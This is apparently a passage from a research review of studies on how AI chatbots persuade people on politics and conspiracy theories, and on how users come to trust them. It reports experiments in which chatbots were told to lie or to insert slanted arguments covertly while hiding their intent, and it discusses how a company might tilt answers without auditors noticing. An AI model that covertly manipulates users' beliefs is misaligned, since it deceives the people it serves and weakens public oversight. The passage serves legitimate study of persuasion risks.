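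Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbot was allowed to lie and argued either for the theory or against it. Belief rose substantially when it argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, and the true side had no consistent advantage. People the chatbot misled rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people it corrected.

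The same experiments also gave some grounds for optimism. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for them did, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Telling the chatbot to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Honesty probably weakens a persuader more here than in ordinary politics, because there is plenty of true evidence on both sides of a debate about tax but little for a conspiracy theory.

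The AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, collects randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that, in the Observatory's November 2026 release, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. So the finding that chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs doesn't rest on one team's study. The two results are consistent if people respond to a well-argued case and mostly rely on the chatbot to make sure it is true.

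### Against advertisements and expert humans

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how much a person or an advertisement could persuade the same audience. In an August 2025 experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned some participants to talk with a chatbot and others to watch a real 30-to-60-second advertisement arguing that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The advertisement raised the share who supported this by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

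The researchers had planned the same comparison for arguments against a higher minimum wage, but the video advertisement failed to play. They instead used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. Participants in these conversations read several hundred words over about seven turns, so the chatbots had more time to make their case and could also reply to participants.

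In the November round, which compared newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percent of people to the chatbot's side, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. The margins of error on these averages overlap heavily, but the order was the same on both issues, and Claude also came first and Grok last in most of the August comparisons. Every model was more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. The cause could be the models, the two issues or the participants, because the chatbot always argued for the side the participant opposed, so liberal and conservative arguments went to different people.

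This benchmark casts doubt on how much facts matter to persuasion. It told chatbots to provide evidence, using the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, but this didn't make them more persuasive overall. The instruction made Claude slightly more persuasive and roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations, and found that citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting something to do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link to persuasion. But a chatbot may make such suggestions only when the person already sounds convinced, so the link doesn't show that they persuade people. Both rounds covered only two well-known issues, and most people had probably already heard the main facts about them.

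Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found stronger support for the role of facts. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. Participants typed with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a human or an AI.

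| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see its instructions, reread their own conversations with notes on how well each had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with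 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

The coached debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can tell a reader in a short time, rather than from special psychological insight.

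The format favoured fast typists, since human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so they lacked the trust that a friend or a doctor starts with. Humans might also be more persuasive face to face.

### Signatures and donations

People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to act. Their two experiments, published in April and later in *PNAS*, involved 14,779 British adults and real petitions from campaigning organisations on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation averaging seven minutes, participants could open the petition's page, enter their name and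 email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to get people to act, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot also donated about 5 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

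How much a chatbot changed opinions didn't seem to be linked at all to how many signatures it gained, although persuasion is usually assumed to weaken between opinion and action. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few cases, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the two were unrelated. Versions of the chatbot that people felt they had learned more from changed opinions more, but how much people felt they had learned had no relation to signing. The instruction to give facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at producing signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine every strategy and 21.2 for helping people plan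 when and how they would act.

The likely reason is that the changes in opinion and the additional signatures came mostly from different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who already had. Someone who already wants a fairer voting system doesn't need another argument for it, but may need to be asked to sign. Campaigners call this kind of prompting mobilisation, and it makes up much of their work on election day.

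Mobilisation is weak evidence of blind trust. The supporter who signs has acted on a view she already held, and she could have rejected every factual claim in the conversation and still signed. Mobilisation still matters for elections, because a chatbot can change the outcome without changing anyone's mind, simply by getting one side's supporters to act. This effect would not show up in a survey of opinions before and after. It is uncertain how far the finding extends to voting, since signing takes a minute with the page already open, whereas voting usually means going somewhere on a particular day.

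Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts also included a fundraising test. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve, so facts about an action can move people to take it. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice, and found no detectable effect from the earlier conversations with either the canvassers or Claude.

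### Responding to reasons without checking them

In most of these experiments, a chatbot that gave more evidence changed more opinions, and telling it to use moral appeals instead made it less effective. The content of the arguments wouldn't matter much if people followed chatbots blindly. Participants seem to have revised their views based on the reasons the chatbot gave.

Participants apparently didn't separate true reasons from false ones. In the comparison with human experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked just as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

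This evidence about checking is indirect, since it comes from people's opinions and ratings rather than a record of what they looked up. Still, anyone who had checked a good share of the claims would have caught some of the false ones and trusted the partner less. The format also made checking very difficult. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, a participant had about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each one. A voter at home could stop and open another tab, but a long, confident answer may make her feel she doesn't need to.

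Accepting such claims can be reasonable, since about four-fifths of those in the 707-issue experiments were accurate. People over-relied on the chatbots to the extent that they based their new opinions on the inaccurate claims.

The effect also probably doesn't depend on any special faith in AI. Participants in the comparison with experts didn't know what they were talking to, and the human persuaders who made more claims also had more effect. Reading a single message had about two-thirds the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o. A good leaflet can do most of what these chatbots do, but the chatbots also reply to each objection and provide far more material than a person could type.

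Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the danger limits itself. On this view, participants give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, but if models start to spread lies, people will trust them less and the persuasion will stop working. Trust should adjust this way, but it can only do so if people find out that they have been misled. The participants who heard more false claims did not notice, and those whom a chatbot talked into a conspiracy theory ended up trusting AI more. Correction would have to come from outside the conversation, through journalists, auditors or other users, after people had already been persuaded.

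### Were participants paid to be persuaded?

All these experiments took place in surveys, mostly with people who take part in studies for money. A sceptic can object that participants listened because they were paid to, knew the chatbot would argue with them, and perhaps gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The last of these suspicions, that participants were trying to please the researcher, is the easiest to test. It might explain a shift of a few points on a scale, but it is less convincing as a reason for people to give a campaign group their real name and email address, or to give away part of their pay. It is also a poor explanation for opinions that stayed changed. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the comparison with human experts to rate the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had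 shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The 11 points that disappeared from the AI's effect might include some politeness along with ordinary forgetting, and the follow-up can't separate the two.

People who know that a chatbot will argue with them should be more guarded, so knowing probably lowers the effects. For example, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Not every participant knew, though. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Many participants must have guessed once the conversation turned to a petition, but by then they had heard part of the case.

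Payment is the more serious problem, because it gets people to read messages they might otherwise ignore. Participants in the 707-issue experiments could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they signed up, opened the chat and read the first messages because someone was paying them. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently to one. The eight-week field experiment also found that opportunities for political persuasion were rare in ordinary use.

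## A field experiment in everyday use

In the persuasion experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk about politics. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla wanted to know what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot, got thousands of voters to use it for three months, and had it add political arguments to some of the conversations without telling the voters. They reported the results in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

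### Three months with a custom chatbot

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and the researchers kept the 3,160 who stayed active. About 52 percent of this group were registered Democrats, compared with 39 percent of all registered voters in the three states. The group was also more likely to have voted in 2024.

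The chatbot worked much like a commercial one, with web search, file uploads, a voice mode and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import their instructions and preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim, to get used to the chatbot before the experiment began. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

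The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions attached, as the subject. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it doesn't divide the parties neatly, so opinions should be easy to move. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which people often discuss with chatbots. AI companies have taken an interest in UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI, so a company might want to influence its users' views on it.

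In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. Supporters heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

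Under the hidden instruction, when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the model was to mention UBI in passing, explain what it is, and add one or two sentences supporting its assigned side. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if no natural opening came up. A second model looked for insertions that seemed forced and deleted any in a reply's last paragraph. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topics they chose.

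### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved them towards the side the chatbot had argued for, and how they rated the chatbot.

| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
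| Shift in a hypothetical vote on UBI | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rated the chatbot as more biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |
| Felt more that it was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

For the hypothetical vote, the researchers counted support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a yes and every other answer as a no. They chose this analysis after seeing the data.

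The covert effect is small and may be zero. It is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD. For the hypothetical vote, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The researchers also asked one of the UBI questions in seven weekly surveys, and they detected no effect in any week and no growth over time. This counts against the idea that small effects build up over many conversations, though much of the covert group first encountered UBI in the last three weeks.

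The tenfold difference partly reflects timing. The overt group answered minutes after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read a sentence about UBI three weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, and at that rate 21 points would fall to about 7.

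### Rarity explains only part of it

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without these additions, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even then, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, or about two per person.

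The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned UBI. It sometimes hedged, especially when it was supposed to oppose UBI, and often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. The researchers therefore also measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points.

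The 51 points make it possible to estimate the effect on the people whom the arguments reached. The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average across everyone assigned to the covert group, including those who never encountered UBI. Suppose 100 people are in the group and the assignment leads 51 of them to hear the argument. If the other 49 don't change their views, the 51 must account for the whole average:

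effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure is 0.068, close enough that rounding could explain the difference. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If a hedged mention also changed opinions, the true effect of hearing the argument is even smaller.

Limited reach explains only part of the covert group's smaller effect. If the people reached had moved about as much as the overt group, by 0.36 SD, the average for the whole covert group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that. So the failure to reach people roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message when it did reach them cut it by another factor of about five.

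The researchers also replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The effect on opinions was no larger in the third of the covert group with the most predicted openings, who averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, than in the third with the fewest, who averaged 0.78. This only compares about one brief argument with about two, so it can't show whether twenty would have a larger effect.

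The covert message was also short. Sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. Users in the covert conversations were usually trying to get something else done. The chatbots in the earlier experiments persuaded people by making many claims and replying to their objections, which a sentence or two at the end of an answer about rent can't do.

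The effect probably also faded over time. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or an estimated 0.14 SD for those reached, about two-fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the effect fell to 0.059 SD. These people weren't a random sample, since how they used the chatbot put them in the group.

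### When people discuss the subject anyway

A shorter experiment on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can work better when the conversation is already about the subject. During the four-week introduction, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half of participants, the model had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer its harms. For the other half, it had to give a balanced account.

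The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 SD in its direction, about five times the covert UBI effect. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not preregister this test. But comparing it with a balanced chatbot isolates the effect of the slant, and the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which slanted chatbots passed as ordinary assistants.

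This may be the better guide to what happens when a voter asks a slanted chatbot about an election. The voter has raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to bring it up and can devote the whole answer to it. The UBI experiment is more relevant to the fear that a company could change the views of people who never ask about politics, and it found very little effect on them.

### Suspicion without a loss of trust

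Participants didn't know about the hidden instruction, but some seem to have sensed it. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. The researchers added these questions late and treat the results as exploratory. All four differences are only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

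Their trust in the chatbot was 0.026 SD higher than that of the other two groups, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 0.035 SD. They also sent about as many messages as the other groups. Some people were therefore suspicious enough to lose some enthusiasm for the chatbot, but this did not show in their stated trust or in how much they used it.

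Trust may have responded too weakly to a real fault, the kind of poor calibration that Lee and See describe, or it may have held steady for a good reason. In nearly 97 percent of conversations the chatbot didn't mention UBI at all, and its help with recipes or spreadsheets was as good as what the control group got. The researchers asked about trust in the chatbot as a whole, so someone who had stopped believing it on UBI could still have reported high trust. Participants were also paid to keep chatting, which may explain why their use didn't drop.

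People in the overt group rated their conversation as far more biased than the control group rated a chat about autumn, and they clearly felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they still moved by 21 points. Recognising that a chatbot is taking a side evidently doesn't stop people from accepting its arguments, although the experiment can't show whether they would have moved further if they hadn't noticed the bias.

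If blind trust drove the covert effect, people who trusted the chatbot most should have moved most. Those who trusted it before the experiment moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Confirming a difference this small would require a much larger experiment.

Participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users. The consent form said they might encounter persuasive information, and they knew researchers ran the chatbot. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the arguments began, while many people have relied on the same commercial chatbot for years.

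A company that tried this would risk annoying its users. Velez and colleagues replayed 437 opening messages from covert conversations, this time telling the model to persuade openly. A separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower. Arguing harder would probably change more opinions, but it would also make the chatbot less pleasant to use and its slant easier for auditors to find.

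### From an experiment to an election

The effect of chatbots on an electorate depends on how many voters have a persuasive conversation and how much it moves them:

effect on voters = share reached × effect when reached

Based on Pew's figures, about 3.2 percent of American adults were using chatbots for suggestions on choosing a candidate in October 2026. If each of them had a conversation as persuasive as the overt one about UBI, and every conversation pushed towards the same side, that side's share of the vote would rise by 0.032 × 21, or about 0.67 percentage points. Each vote gained would also be a vote lost by the other side, so the gap between two candidates would change by about 1.3 points.

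This estimate is high for several reasons. The effects of different companies' chatbots, or of one chatbot advising different users, would partly cancel out. The 21-point figure comes from people who heard arguments against their own view, but many voters who ask a chatbot for advice already favour the side it would recommend, so their votes wouldn't switch. Most voters also have firmer opinions about candidates than about UBI. Finally, the effect was measured soon after the conversation, which is realistic for someone filling in a ballot with a chatbot open but not for someone who asked in September.

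For covert persuasion, the 1-point effect on the hypothetical vote should be multiplied only by the share of voters who use a chatbot with the hidden instruction. That effect already includes people whom the argument never reached, so multiplying it by the 60 percent exposure would adjust for them twice. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if every company gave its chatbot the same instruction, the effect would be about half a point. That would require a conspiracy among competitors and an issue as easy to argue as UBI, and the true effect could well be zero.

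Everyday conversations give a chatbot fewer chances to argue about elections than about UBI. During the experiment, only 0.7 percent of the platform's conversations concerned the midterms, similar to the half a percent that Anthropic found for elections and voting on Claude. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for everyday questions about money and work. A chatbot told to argue about abortion would have to wait a long time for a relevant conversation or bring the subject up in unrelated ones, as Grok did with "white genocide" in May 2025.

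### The case against alarm

The difficulty of reaching people is also central to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, wrote it in September, before the UBI results appeared. He accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part." He argues that it is harder to get people's attention and to change views they already hold, and that these obstacles will limit what persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future.

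Simon gives further reasons in an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. People are generally sceptical of political messages, and a persuasive one has to compete with everything else on their screens. They also discount information from politicians and news outlets they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. Simon thinks the greater danger is that careless use of AI by governments, parties and newsrooms will erode people's trust in those institutions, even if AI barely affects any election.

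The UBI experiment supports the argument about attention, because the chatbot struggled to bring up even a subject that its designers had picked for being easy to bring up. The experiment gives less support to the argument about discounting, because the overt group's views shifted a lot even though they had good reason to discount what they read. People may resist a chatbot they distrust mainly by not starting a conversation with it.

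Past elections fit Simon's account too, but they are harder to interpret. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar case about the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

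That is weak evidence about chatbots. Most of the money went to advertisements, which can't respond to viewers, and many things besides AI can make polls miss in one direction. The Republicans might have done worse without the spending. Polls that were off by four points also couldn't detect an effect of half a point.

Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more direct. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI to text with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved 21 percentage points, as the overt group did in the UBI experiment, the average shift among targeted voters would have been less than 0.4 points (0.017 × 21).

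### What it costs to reach a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate what it costs to get people's attention. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who wrote that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance among people whom researchers have paid to receive the message, whereas campaigns have to pay for both steps.

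Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 10,000 people to measure acceptance. In the first, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. The conversation and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect of each was about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot had no consistent advantage.

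The first experiment also tested whether people follow a chatbot because it is an AI. Claude introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. It was equally persuasive in both cases, both immediately and five weeks later, which is hard to explain if people defer especially to AI.

To estimate the cost of getting a message to someone, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering a dollar. They also calculated the cost of paying people on Prolific. For comparison, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. In each case, they calculated the cost per vote by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person.

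| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, same route with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the work has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with a range of $48 to $75. The apparent cost advantage of chatbots over advertising in these figures depends on an uneven assumption. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The table applies the lowest answer to the YouTube advertisement but makes no reduction for the chatbots.

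With the median instead, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per vote about $7. If the chatbots' effects shrank by the same amount, a vote won through them would cost about $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, and they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less readily than those on Prolific. Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer models beat a campaign advertisement on the same tuition issue by 20 points to about 13. An advantage of that size would still reduce the cost per vote by only about a third.

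A chatbot campaign is limited by how many people will talk to the chatbot, as well as by money. The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or under 1 percent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04 percent of the people who saw it. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

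A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have these costs, because anyone who asks the chatbot about politics has already opened the app. The cost framework therefore applies more to campaigns and foreign governments than to chatbot companies.

### Replies to the case against alarm

Small effects can still decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues note about their own result, and many races end with a margin below the 1.3 points calculated above. But a small effect can change the winner only if it consistently favours one side and the race is unusually close. The same is true of advertising, canvassing and the weather on election day.

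A stronger reply is that use is rising. The calculated effect is proportional to the share of voters reached, so if 15 percent of adults asked chatbots how to choose, instead of 3 percent, the upper estimate would be just over 3 points. Velez and colleagues also expect that the people who now discuss politics with chatbots are the most politically engaged, whose opinions are the hardest to change. If less interested voters start asking too, the average effect on each voter reached could also grow.

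The UBI experiment changed only the system prompt, but developers can also make chatbots more persuasive through further training, as the 707-issue experiments found. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison, the chatbots beat elite debaters. But LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a caution from the researchers who ran the 707-issue experiments that the long, information-dense conversations in which chatbots persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in the real world. Better training would strengthen the effect on people who encounter a political argument, but it would do little to bring an argument about UBI into a conversation on an unrelated topic.

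The experiment covered only UBI, which the researchers chose because opinions on it should be easy to move. They therefore expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. But a company could also tilt its chatbot's answers slightly to the left or right on every subject, or have it search slanted sources, and the experiment tested neither. Such a tilt would create many more opportunities to influence users than UBI did, but it would also give auditors many more answers in which to detect it.

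The 21-point effect for UBI is a more plausible guide to ballot measures and judicial races than to a race for president, because few voters have firm views on most of them. Anthropic found that voters also ask for help with these contests more often. No experiment has yet measured how people vote in them after asking a chatbot.

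## How trust in a chatbot forms and when it weakens

The covert group in the UBI experiment kept trusting a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their minds. In the persuasion experiments, people accepted dozens of claims they had no time to check. Researchers have tried to explain this trust by looking at how capable, neutral, familiar, personal and agreeable a chatbot seems. A chatbot can seem all of these things and still give unfair political answers.

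### Apparent competence

*When the bot walks the talk* (Lalot and Bertram, 2024) applies a model of trust between people, in which we trust others who seem able, honest and kind. In the main study, 1,001 people rated an invented chatbot called Conversea after reading examples of its conversations and imagining that they were using it. People trusted it more if it seemed able and honest, while kindness mattered less. Those who trusted it more were also more willing to use it and to tell it about themselves.

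Much of this evidence consists of correlations between answers within one survey about a chatbot that nobody used. It suggests what people look for, but voters can't observe a chatbot's ability or honesty directly. They have to guess at both from its fluent, confident prose, and they can guess wrong. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that trust often comes from design choices that exploit cognitive biases rather than from proven reliability, and they suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople.

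Fluency alone isn't always enough to persuade people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when it was badly justified. So users do react to weak reasons, but that won't protect them from a slanted answer that is well justified.

*Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) reports that participants also credited ability and honesty to Conversea itself, not only to the company behind it. This habit could be risky in politics because companies write chatbots' hidden instructions, and a user who considers only whether the chatbot seems honest may never consider what its owner wants.

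### Apparent neutrality

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to a policy position they opposed when told that the message came from an AI than when told it came from a person. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala suggests that people see AI as well informed, free of inherent bias and not trying to persuade them.

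Psychologists call the belief that machines are objective and accurate the machine heuristic. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) examined its role in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of picking one. An AI tool gave participants search results that either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in a tone that was either neutral or highly flattering. The slant of the information had a strong effect on opinions, and the flattery had a smaller one.

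People who believed more strongly that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slant, but people who already trusted AI were less susceptible. Perhaps people who trust AI have often used it enough to see its mistakes, while people who think a machine can't take sides have no reason to look for a slant. The experiment didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between people could explain both results. Participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting resisted both the slant and the flattery better.

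Not everyone sees AI as neutral. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the other political side, and were just as unwilling to read it. They strongly preferred outlets that shared their views. This conflicts less with Tormala's result than it seems to, because he compared AI with a human who disagrees with the reader, whereas Zoizner and colleagues compared it with news organisations, including ones that readers already liked. AI may seem fairer than an opponent but less reliable than a favourite newspaper. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

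### Familiarity

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. A control group used a chatbot that remembered nothing from one day to the next. The second group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 points with each session, or by more than half a point over the five days. Ratings of its usefulness rose at the same rate. People also felt closer to it and became slightly more willing to take its advice, but they didn't rate its responses as any more appropriate. In the control group, the rise can't be explained by the chatbot learning about its users. The experiment had no group that answered the surveys without using a chatbot,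 so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Relationship advice differs from political advice in that a user can partly judge it by trying it out. But trust in the UBI researchers' chatbot also rose slightly during its first four weeks, when people used it for all kinds of tasks. A voter who has found a chatbot reliable on recipes and spreadsheets may also trust its answer about the Senate race, even though she has no record of its accuracy there.

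Familiarity with a chatbot can also make people less inclined to ask others for advice. After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been before. Someone who consults fewer people has fewer chances to find out that a chatbot's answer was one-sided.

### Personalisation

The experiments mostly found that people don't trust a chatbot more when it knows things about them. In Lalot and Bertram's study, one version of the chatbot Conversea used people's names and referred to earlier conversations. Participants rated it as more able and kinder than an impersonal version, and they were more willing to use it because it seemed more human, but they didn't trust it more.

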